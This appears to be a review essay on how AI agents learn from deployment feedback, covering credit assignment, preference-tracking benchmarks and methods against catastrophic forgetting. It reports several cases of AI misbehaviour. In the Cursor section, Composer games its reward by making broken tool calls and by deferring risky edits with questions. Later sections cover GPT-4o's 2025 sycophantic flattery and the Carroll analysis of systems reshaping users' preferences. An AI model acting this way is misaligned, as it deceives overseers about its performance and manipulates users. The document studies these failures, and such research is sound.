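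Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, calls this equal treatment a crude approximation that works for shorter attempts. Over many attempts, an irrelevant phrase turns up about as often in successes as in failures, so the rewards and penalties it receives mostly cancel out. Credit assignment is much harder for agents, which often take 10 to 100 turns. In one software-repair set-up, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the only serious mistake was at turn 3, dozens of good actions after it receive the same penalty.

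A more exact method is to return to the moment before a decision, take a different action, and let both versions run to the end. The average difference in results, over enough repetitions, measures how much the decision mattered. This is possible in a simulator, but an office that has sent a client a letter can't go back and send a different one to compare the results.

Zhang also proves that a written log may not even show whether a decision helped or hurt. Suppose the assistant offers instalments to every client who sounds worried on the phone and to nobody else, the log leaves out the phone calls, and all the clients pay. The worried clients may have paid only because of the offer. Or they may have been going to pay anyway, and the offer would have led the calm clients to stop paying. The log would be the same in both cases.

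Researchers often train a critic, a model that estimates how much each step contributed to the result. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) reports that its critic raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points on tests of language agents. These estimates are predictions, and Zhang argues that researchers need to check them against real alternatives before treating them as causal.

### How many outcomes it takes

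Rare feedback is a problem even when there is only one decision to evaluate. Suppose the assistant settles one large dispute a week, and the manager wants to know whether phoning the client before writing raises the success rate from 50 to 55 percent. A standard formula gives the number of outcomes needed for each approach:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

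The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With success rates of 0.50 and 0.55, *n* is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 outcomes for each approach. At one outcome a week, that takes 30 years per approach, or 60 years for a single worker trying both.

A fleet of 3,120 copies, each settling one dispute a week, would collect the same evidence in a week, and about 22,000 copies would do it in a day. This is a large advantage over human workers, who can't merge their experience so directly. But pooling experience doesn't shorten the delay before each result. If a dispute takes three months to settle, even a million copies would wait three months for their first results.

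Pooling also works only if the copies face the same problem. Thousands of firms reconcile invoices in similar ways, so a better method at one firm will probably help at the others. But if phoning first raised the success rate by five points at half of the firms and lowered it by five points at the rest, the pooled data would show no difference. Each firm would have to use its own disputes to find out what works for its clients, which would again take 60 years.

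Large effects are much easier to detect. Telling a 70 percent success rate from a 50 percent one takes about 90 outcomes for each approach, and telling 90 percent from 50 takes about 17. Where skill gives only a slight edge over chance, as in predicting stock returns, the difference may be 51 percent versus 50, which takes about 39,000 outcomes for each approach to detect. A single firm can therefore learn from its own results that a method is much worse than another, but rarely that it is slightly worse.

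### Live updates at Cursor

The clearest deployed examples of learning from live feedback come from Cursor, a code editor now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept. In September 2025, Cursor described how it trains this model on users' responses.

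Part of the problem was teaching the model when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25 percent, which trains the model to withhold its less promising suggestions. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher.

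Each update must be calculated from responses to the current version of the model, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh data. This cycle took between one and a half and two hours. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. If only one request in a hundred led to a visible suggestion, Cursor would still collect 3,120 outcomes in about a minute. Each outcome arrives almost immediately and concerns a single suggestion, so this feedback is not rare, late or very unclear.

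Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a harder task because it works through many steps. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) describes a training cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and checks that the new version has not lost abilities before releasing it. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

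Most of this feedback arrived within an hour of the edit, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who wrote the post, found it noisy enough to need large batches. The model also learned to exploit gaps in the feedback. The engineers had been discarding examples in which Composer called a software tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making broken calls when it was likely to fail a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

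In both cases, the company updates one model that all its users share. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) cited Tab's frequent updates but noted that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would fit each one's habits better but have much less data to learn from. They also expect agents to work for hours without a user's input. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer in one respect, because the user would judge a finished piece of work.

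### Replies and corrections

A written reply can contain far more information than a click. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains a personal agent on whatever happens after each of its actions, such as the user's next message. A judge model reads that message and rates the action as good, bad or neutral. If the user writes something like "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a short hint.

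The system then runs the same model with the hint in its context window and compares the probabilities it gives to each token with and without the hint. Training moves the probabilities without the hint towards those with it, a form of distillation in which the model learns to act as if it had the hint. This correction adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens, while the judge's vote raises or lowers the probability of the whole reply.

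Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a similar remedy for long coding jobs. One call to a tool that doesn't exist, among hundreds of valid calls, barely changes the final reward. The engineers insert a hint listing the available tools at the point of the mistake and train the model to behave as if it had seen the hint.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on three simulated users: a student who wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted how many sessions the agent needed before its first reply satisfied a user three times in a row. When the three users shared a model, training its weights took an average of 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.5 for the same agent using notes saved by Mem0. When each user had a separate model, training was about as fast as saving notes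 (15.0 sessions versus 15.1).

This feedback was very easy to learn from because it came on the next turn, and the users were language models instructed to ask for a revision whenever a reply broke a simple rule, such as a minimum length of 100 tokens. Real users often give up or correct the work themselves without explaining why.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, left the weights frozen and stored lessons as text. They work for the company behind Spark, the memory system in the experiment. Agents handled 97 simulated requests from bank customers, attempting each request four times, and could always search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, agents with memory wrote down a rule linking a situation to an action. One group learned only whether the attempt had succeeded. The other also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. These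 are the results for the model Mistral Large:

| Feedback | Attempts that succeeded (%) | Solved at least once, out of 84 tasks the baseline never solved | Successes repeated on the next attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (document search only) | 6.4 | 0 | Not comparable |
| Verdicts | 10.3 | 5 | 88 |
| Verdicts and corrections | 17.0 | 22 | 65 |

Corrections raised the success rate to about 2.6 times the baseline, while verdicts alone raised it to 1.6 times. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8 to 39.7 percent, so the benefit was not limited to a weak model.

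The feedback came after every attempt and contained no errors, so Tablan and colleagues did not test late or mistaken feedback. The agents also retried the same requests, so a rule from a failed attempt could contain the exact values they needed next time. On first attempts, agents with memory did about as well as agents without it, even though most of those with memory could already read lessons from other requests. The lessons seem to have helped mainly with the requests that produced them.

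The rules were still more than stored answers, because the customer's wording varied and the rules helped a different model. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9 percent of the time with the rules that Sonnet had collected, which was better than with its own. Agents can therefore pool what they learn through text as well as through weights, as long as they face the same requests.

A correction helps so much because someone else has already done most of the credit assignment. The software in this experiment even marked where the agent's actions differed from the correct ones. An agent told only whether it succeeded or failed can easily draw the wrong lesson, so Tablan and colleagues let it record what to avoid after a failure but not what to do instead. The agent in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) can use a new lesson immediately but treats it as provisional until later tasks support it.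 When the final result is the only evidence, a failure counts against a lesson only if the agent got stuck in a detectable loop. Other failures remain inconclusive. This keeps the agent from rejecting good lessons because of bad luck, but it learns little from most failures.

### Consequences that take weeks

No published test from 2026 appears to follow a workplace agent through real delays of weeks. The closest is a simulation, SMB Bench, which Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) describe in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*. An agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 simulated days. The agent starts a new conversation each morning, in which it can read the business records and its own notes. In most versions, restaurants that receive less than they ordered gradually order less over the following weeks. The agent can prevent this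 by buying locally to cover shortages, at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule that did not learn. The best, GPT-6 Astra, averaged a profit of $7,749 per quarter, compared with $6,412 for the fixed rule and $10,795 for a program based on expert practice.

Bansal and colleagues then examined 323 quarters, run by nine of the models, in which shortages drove orders down. In 21.4 percent of these quarters, the agent wrote that its own short deliveries had caused the fall. In only 3.7 percent of the 323 did it also protect all six customers within the next three mornings. Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 runs but never protected all six customers that quickly. On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the fall to outside demand, and it did not start protecting customers until day 71. These figures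 somewhat understate the agents' performance, because some models protected most customers early and had little left to change.

Failing to act on a correct diagnosis is a different problem from failing to find the cause. In 50 cases after long shortages, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote notes calling for more stock, but they raised their orders in only eight of those cases. The simulation let Bansal and colleagues return to those mornings and place the orders that the notes called for, which improved the quarter's result by 1.3 to 2.7 percent of sales.

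Training can reduce this gap. The researchers restarted the simulation from mornings in old runs and trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on what followed. In a business the model had never seen, the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25 to 8 percent, though the improvement in average profit could have been due to chance. The training came before the model entered the new business, so it taught a general habit of protecting customers rather than the causes at work in a particular firm.

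Forecasting offers feedback that is late but clear. A system can save each forecast and match it to one outcome later, so the delay creates little confusion about which forecast the outcome belongs to. *FutureWorld* (2026) asks agents for the probability of real events, waits until each event's scheduled date to look up what happened, and then computes the reward. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also trains on real outcomes, with larger penalties for confident mistakes, and reports better forecasts than those of a much larger model of the same generation. However, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can earn a reward while a well-supported forecast goes wrong.

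### Learning from a single audit

An accountant who sees one audit a year will never see 1,560 of them, but can still learn from the first. The simplest way is to ask the auditor for an explanation. The accountant can also look for intermediate signs, such as a monthly total that did not match the bank statement, and use knowledge of how errors arise. If money from the spring appears in the wrong year, someone may have recorded sales by payment date when the rules required the delivery date. With that causal model, the accountant can rule out most of the thousands of entries and choose which ones to check. People also make mistakes this way, because a plausible explanation for one bad result can be wrong.

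The experiments with corrections show that agents can use explanations well, but someone has to supply them. Intermediate signs of progress are most useful where software can check them, as when a program fails a test halfway through a coding job. Wang and colleagues found that adding a score for each step to the final reward raised an agent's result from 0.19 to 0.25 on tasks that required software tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks that required operating a screen. Forecasting researchers are trying rubrics, which are lists of criteria for good research, to give an agent some feedback before the predicted event happens. But an early sign can differ from the eventual goal. For example, using a user's approval as feedback can reward flattery.

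Agents are less dependable at using causal models, though they can reason about how an accounting error might arise. The clearest success in SMB Bench came from comparing customers. On day 2, Gemini 4 Argon protected two of the six customers. By day 10, orders from the other four had roughly halved, while those from the protected two had not fallen. The effect was large enough for the agent to notice with only six customers, and it protected the remaining four that morning.

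The accounts assistant could set up such a comparison by sending a new kind of reminder to a random half of its clients and recording who received it. The manager would have to accept that some clients might get the worse version. Because one firm has relatively few clients, the comparison could reveal only a large difference.

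## Can systems keep up with what people want as it changes?

The assistant needs only factual memory to store a stated preference, such as the accounts manager's request for reports under two pages.

Often, though, the manager deletes the last few pages without comment. The assistant then has to infer why, and several explanations fit. The manager may want less text or fewer tables, or may be preparing a version for a busy director. A preference the assistant has inferred correctly can also go out of date. Suppose the manager is promoted and now has to defend the figures to the board. Two pages may no longer be enough, but nobody has withdrawn the old instruction, so a perfect database would keep returning it.

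Training also gives the model tendencies of its own, such as writing at length or praising whatever a user suggests. A note can suppress such a tendency for one user, but it remains in the weights and still appears for anyone without such a note. Removing it takes more training, which affects every user of that model.

### Profiles and preference training

Current assistants personalise mainly through text in the context window. Users write some of it themselves, for example by using ChatGPT's custom instructions to make standing requests about how it should behave. Other text is a profile of the user that a model writes from past conversations, and the harness places it before the next question.

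Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, describe a simple way to keep such a profile current:

*M*(*i*) = *f*(*C*(*i*), *M*(*i*−1))

Here *C*(*i*) is the latest stretch of conversation, *M*(*i*−1) is the old profile, and *f* is the model that combines them into a new profile of at most 2,048 tokens. The user can read and correct the profile.

Preference training happens before release and changes the model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company uses reinforcement learning with a mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response. Jiang and colleagues point out that such training mostly captures the preferences of a population. If most raters like detailed explanations, the model will tend to write them for the accounts manager too.

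### Tests of unstated preferences

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduced PrefEval, a test that pairs 1,000 preferences with later questions and puts up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between them. The preferences stay fixed in PrefEval, but PersonaMem, a test from *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), follows 20 invented people whose preferences change as things happen to them.

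The second version of *PersonaMem* tests whether models can infer preferences that users rarely state, as with the manager's silent deletions. Its 1,000 invented users reveal their preferences in passing, for instance by asking for help with an email that mentions what they eat. The model chooses among four reasonable replies, only one of which suits the user. Leading OpenAI models of 2025 chose correctly 37 to 48 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Removing irrelevant conversations, which cut the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, did not help significantly, so the main difficulty was interpreting the evidence.

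The models partly relied on stereotypes. They got 49 percent right when a preference was typical of someone with the user's background and 33 percent when it contradicted the stereotype. They did worst, at 17.5 percent, when they had to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's. An accounts assistant could make the same mistake if the manager forwarded an auditor's request for more detail and the assistant took it as the manager's own preference. Training helped considerably. A small model that practised writing and using profiles reached 55 percent, compared with 46 percent for GPT-5-Chat. It learned this general skill before use, but its knowledge of each user was stored in the written profile.

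### Noticing a change

The third version, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), builds its users from more than a million anonymized social-media interactions. One task checks whether a system stops relying on a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, after the interest has expired. GPT-5.5 did best with a written profile, scoring about 80 percent, but it still used the outdated interest in 26 percent of cases. With facts retrieved by Mem0, which can match a question's topic but no longer be true of the user, it scored 57 percent and used the outdated interest in 51 percent of cases.

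When users lose an interest, they stop mentioning it, which provides some evidence of the change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder kind of change. In its example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice, but never says so. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. Every question offers five replies, and when a preference has changed, one wrong reply usually fits the old preference.

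The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8 percent right. Ten scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had kept only questions that five screening models, some of them among the 25, got wrong without the history. All 25 models chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies, but the average difference was small (29 percent of errors instead of 25). Accuracy was also only 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty came from working out preferences, whether or not they had changed.

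In a smaller experiment that better isolates the problem of change, Li and colleagues tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences, giving them only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra got 27 percent right and Gemini 4 Argon 58 percent, no better than with the full history. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, the scores rose to about 49 and 69 percent. The models often failed to infer the change from conversations that contained the evidence for it.

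Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences was 52 percent with the full history, but at most 43 percent with messages retrieved by searching it. The search may have missed relevant messages because they didn't resemble the question, as with the news about Corvane's chief executive.

A promotion also doesn't always change what someone wants. To make their simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before and after an event they had planned. Only 17.5 percent of the events produced a large shift in two to five of those preferences. An assistant that rewrote the manager's profile after every piece of news would usually replace preferences that had hardly changed. After the promotion, a good assistant would ask whether two pages are still enough.

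### Whose preference counts?

Asking does not help when a person's requests conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The first request may be closer to what she wants on reflection, even though the second is more recent. Similarly, the accounts manager might insist that all figures be checked before they go out, then demand unchecked figures an hour before a deadline.

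Members of an organisation also disagree. Separate profiles can resolve some of these conflicts, since the assistant can write a short report for the manager and a long one for the auditor. Profiles cannot resolve disagreements over a shared decision, such as how firmly to pursue clients who pay late.

Even a large survey of preferences depends on who answers it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgments about chatbot replies. When a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters in Chatbot Arena, which is open to the public, preferred the more agreeable reply by a margin of 23 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, participants slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. A developer could train quite different models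 on these two collections and describe both as following human preferences.

### Preferences that the system can alter

A system that adapts to people can also change what they want. An assistant rewarded when a manager leaves its reports unedited could learn to write appendices so tedious that the manager stops asking for them.

To analyse this, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which a system takes an action *a* and receives a reward *R*. They add θ, which stands for everything about a person that affects how the person judges an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and the same action can earn a different reward once θ has changed. Leaving out the rest of the situation, a designer could add up the rewards over time in at least three ways:

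- by the person's initial preferences: Σ *R*(θ₀, *a*ₜ)
- by the preferences held at each moment: Σ *R*(θₜ, *a*ₜ)
- by the final preferences: Σ *R*(θ_H, *a*ₜ), where *H* is the last moment

In the paper's main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates each exposure −100, but the first one makes him a believer, and he then rates each exposure +100. Suppose the system has three chances to act, and doing nothing scores zero. By Bob's initial preferences, three exposures total −300, so the system should not expose him at all. By the preferences he holds at each moment, they total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system should expose him all three times. By his final preferences, they total 300.

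Following a person's initial preferences can also go wrong, although Bob's case seems to favour it. If Bob had been a believer at the start, a system that followed his initial preferences would keep him a believer and try to reconvert him if he changed his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that followed his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

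We also cannot tell from the numbers whether an influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable, such as one about piano lessons that a pupil might hate at first and later be glad of.

Making the system plan only a short way ahead removes some incentives to influence people, because the system no longer gains from slow persuasion, but it can create others. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click is rewarded for offering clickbait, even though clickbait makes the user trust it less later. The most cautious objective in the paper allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that condition.

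Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count, and an assistant might reach similarly acceptable compromises.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure of this kind in a widely used product happened in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

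OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10 percent of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 40 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, even though the individual scores haven't changed.

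The tests before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI could do this because the update was a separate version and the company still had the old one.

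OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users come to regret, but it would not help in Bob's case, because he ends up satisfied.

Users' love of flattery probably doesn't fully explain why models agree too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often when the user was right. But training can amplify a weak bias. In another experiment, the researchers trained copies of a small model with automated graders. Some graders rewarded values chosen because they seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness, and others rewarded the opposite. The first group of models agreed inappropriately more often than the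 second, by 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps and 3 points after 1,000.

### Using a profile without flattery

Personalisation can cause sycophancy without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A matching profile placed just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the models were responding to the match and not just to the extra text.

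How the system stores what it knows also matters. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports more sycophancy with memory systems than with plain chat history, and traces much of the increase to the step that extracts memories from conversations. But a summary can also help protect privacy. In one *PersonaMem-v3* task, the system had to answer without mentioning a sensitive event in the user's life. Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked private information in 37 percent of cases with the full history and in 6.5 percent with a written profile.

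The case for personalisation is still strong. OpenAI noted that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. Without personalisation, everyone would get the preferences of an average rater, which would suit the accounts manager no better than a good profile would. Systems are also fairly good at following explicit directions. When users in *PersonaMem-v3* asked to see more or less of a topic, the systems scored 73 to 78 out of 100 at ranking later posts accordingly. They scored only 25 to 35 on the harder task of predicting which post a user would engage with next.

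Adapting to someone also doesn't require agreeing with them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement in several models, but argues that a model can recognise a user's political views and still offer other perspectives. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for factual correction. The accounts assistant could use the manager's profile to decide how long a report should be, but ignore it when checking the manager's figures.

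## Can a model's weights be updated in use without damage?

Removing a general habit such as writing long reports requires changing the model's weights, which risks catastrophic forgetting. Since 2025, researchers have found ways to reduce this forgetting considerably, mostly in experiments on small models.

### How new training disturbs old abilities

Suppose a tiny network predicts how many days a client will take to pay. Its prediction is *s* + *a* for shops and *s* + *b* for schools, so both predictions share the weight *s*. All three weights start at zero.

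Shops take 30 days to pay. Training on shops raises *s* and *a* equally, because both have the same effect on the error, until each is 15. Schools take 45 days, but the network now predicts *s* + *b* = 15 for them. If the developer then trains on schools alone, *s* and *b* each rise by 15. The prediction for schools becomes 30 + 15 = 45, which is right. The prediction for shops also becomes 30 + 15 = 45, although shops still take 30 days.

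The network could have learned both facts, since *s* = 15, *a* = 15 and *b* = 30 would make both predictions right. Training did not reach these values because the error on schools contains no information about shops. In a large model, billions of weights are shared in this way.

### Four kinds of remedy

Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. If the developer alternates between shops and schools, the tiny network settles at *s* = 25, *a* = 5 and *b* = 20, which is right for both. Hou and colleagues cite a study of models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters, in which a small amount of replayed text and a suitable learning-rate schedule almost eliminated the loss of old abilities. However, *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model must replay more and more material as it gains experience. Today's models also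 go through many stages of training, and the replayed examples have to protect what the model learned in all of them.

Another remedy penalises changes to important weights. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, adds this term to the error on the new task:

(λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight *i*, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, *b* has no effect on shops, so it can change freely, while the penalty pulls *s* back towards 15. Training ends with *b* = 30, and both predictions are right. Real networks are harder to protect because one weight may matter to many tasks, and a penalty strong enough to preserve all the old tasks can also block new learning.

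A developer can also train only a few parameters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. The developer can remove this addition, called an adapter, to get the original model back. But while the adapter is active, it changes how the model processes every input and can still impair old abilities. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that LoRA forgets less than training all the weights but also learns less.

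The fourth remedy is to train the model on its own outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning uses answers written by someone else, so it pushes the model towards the wording, length and format of those answers as well as their content. When the model writes the answers itself, training can make the better ones more likely without changing so much else. Reinforcement learning works this way, but it needs a score for each answer, and a company may have only examples of good work.

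### Self-distillation

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to train on a model's own outputs without a score. The model first answers a question *x*. A second copy of the model receives the same question together with an expert's demonstration *c*. As in OpenClaw-RL, which used a hint instead of a demonstration, training then moves the first copy's token probabilities towards the second's, by reducing

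*D*(π_θ(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*, *c*))

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In practice, swapping the two distributions in *D* worked best. All the weights can change, but only during a training run, after someone has collected the demonstrations.

The method relies on the second copy being better at the task while still behaving much like the original model. On a test of choosing software tools, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 42 percent of the time alone and 100 percent of the time when shown the relevant demonstration. By the same measure of divergence, the model with a demonstration was about half as far from the original as a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

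In another experiment, the researchers taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Some of the test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

| Method | All details correct (%) | Indirect questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Training on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
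| No training, with the right article in the context window | 91 | 100 |

Self-distillation worked nearly as well as putting the article in the context window, so facts stored in the weights can support inferences when the training method is good enough. The second copy of the model needed to see both the article and a worked answer. When it saw only the article, the share of fully correct answers fell from 89 to 75 percent.

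Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on science questions, software tools and medical questions in turn. Under ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training on the next began. The model kept all three skills when trained with self-distillation, and its scores on general tests did not fall significantly. The researchers acknowledge that some forgetting remains.

The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and about four times as long. It also depends on how well a model learns from an example in its context window. A model with 3 billion parameters did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning, but models with 7 and 14 billion did better by four and seven points, which is encouraging for larger models. The method also needs expert demonstrations, and an accounts office rarely has one for every question. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning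 from ordinary user conversations to future work.

### Changing a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues came closer to learning during use. They gave a model with 1.3 billion parameters a layer of a million memory slots. For each token, the model does four lookups in this layer, and each lookup combines the 32 best-matching slots.

Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and changing them would do widespread damage. To find the slots that are specific to a new fact, the researchers borrowed a formula from document search:

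score(*i*) = *p*ᵢ × log[(*N* + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + 1)]

Here *p*ᵢ is slot *i*'s share of all the lookups for the new text, *N* is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000), and *n*ᵢ is how many of those batches used the slot. If all 1,000 batches used it, the logarithm is zero and so is the score. If only nine did, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

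The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, updating its slots right after each batch of paraphrases of a fact. It trained on the usual error in predicting the next token. Afterwards, its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions had dropped by 11 percent. For the same amount of new learning, the drop was 71 percent with LoRA and 89 percent with full training, which updates all the weights. The researchers used the best optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) for each method. With a simpler optimizer, the model forgot less under LoRA and full training but also learned less.

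The experiment covered only facts, which a searchable database already handles well. Lin and colleagues hope the approach will extend to skills such as coding, where the right experience is harder to look up, but had not tested this. Their model also had memory slots from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding such slots to existing models, again with minimal forgetting. Training all the weights instead severely damaged mathematical reasoning.

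### A network that writes adapters

At the Tokyo company Sakana AI, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, moved the slow part of training to an earlier stage. They trained a second network, *H*, that reads a document *c* and produces a LoRA adapter for the main model:

θ_c = θ + *H*(*c*)

The researchers trained *H* on millions of texts with questions about them. They adjusted *H* until the main model, with the adapter but without the text, answered much as it would with the text in its context window. The trained *H* can produce an adapter for a new document in under a second, with no further training. The accounts assistant could convert Corvane's contract into an adapter, answer questions without rereading it, and delete the adapter when the contract ended.

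The answers would be less reliable, however. On a standard reading test, a 2-billion-parameter model using the adapters got 82.5 percent of the score it got with the text in its context window. On three sets of longer documents, the figures were 86, 53 and 48 percent.

The original weights never change, so nothing is permanently lost, but an active adapter can worsen answers to unrelated questions. When Charakorn and colleagues made adapters from an irrelevant book chapter, the model's score on the reading test's questions fell from 0.175 to 0.126. With adapters made from the sentence "You are a useful assistant", the score fell from 0.201 to 0.096. They suspect that *H* learned to treat every question as being about the document, because its training included no others.

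Training *H* took about five days on eight GPUs, and each main model needs its own version. *Internalizer* (2026) reduces the training needed by sharing most of the second network between main models, and applies this to a model with 284 billion parameters. With an adapter and no document in the window, that model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9 percent of the time, about 22 percentage points better than without the adapter. The paper presents this as a basis for further work, since the adapters still need training and testing on real tasks. *vSFT* (2026) explores a use closer to workplace learning, in which an agent receives new adapters in response to a supervisor's comments.

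### Weights that change at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, redesigned the network so that some of its weights change as it reads. Their model, Hope, adds levels between the context window, which changes with every token, and frozen weights. It divides part of the network into blocks and updates each one after a fixed number of tokens, such as 512 for a faster block and 2,000 for a slower one. Each update applies the sum of the weight changes calculated from the tokens since the block's last update. For language, the signal is again the error in predicting the next token.

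Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they learned, while slow blocks keep information for longer. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still hold it, and in some versions can pass it back. This resembles complementary learning systems theory, which describes a fast store and a slow one, but it uses more than two speeds.

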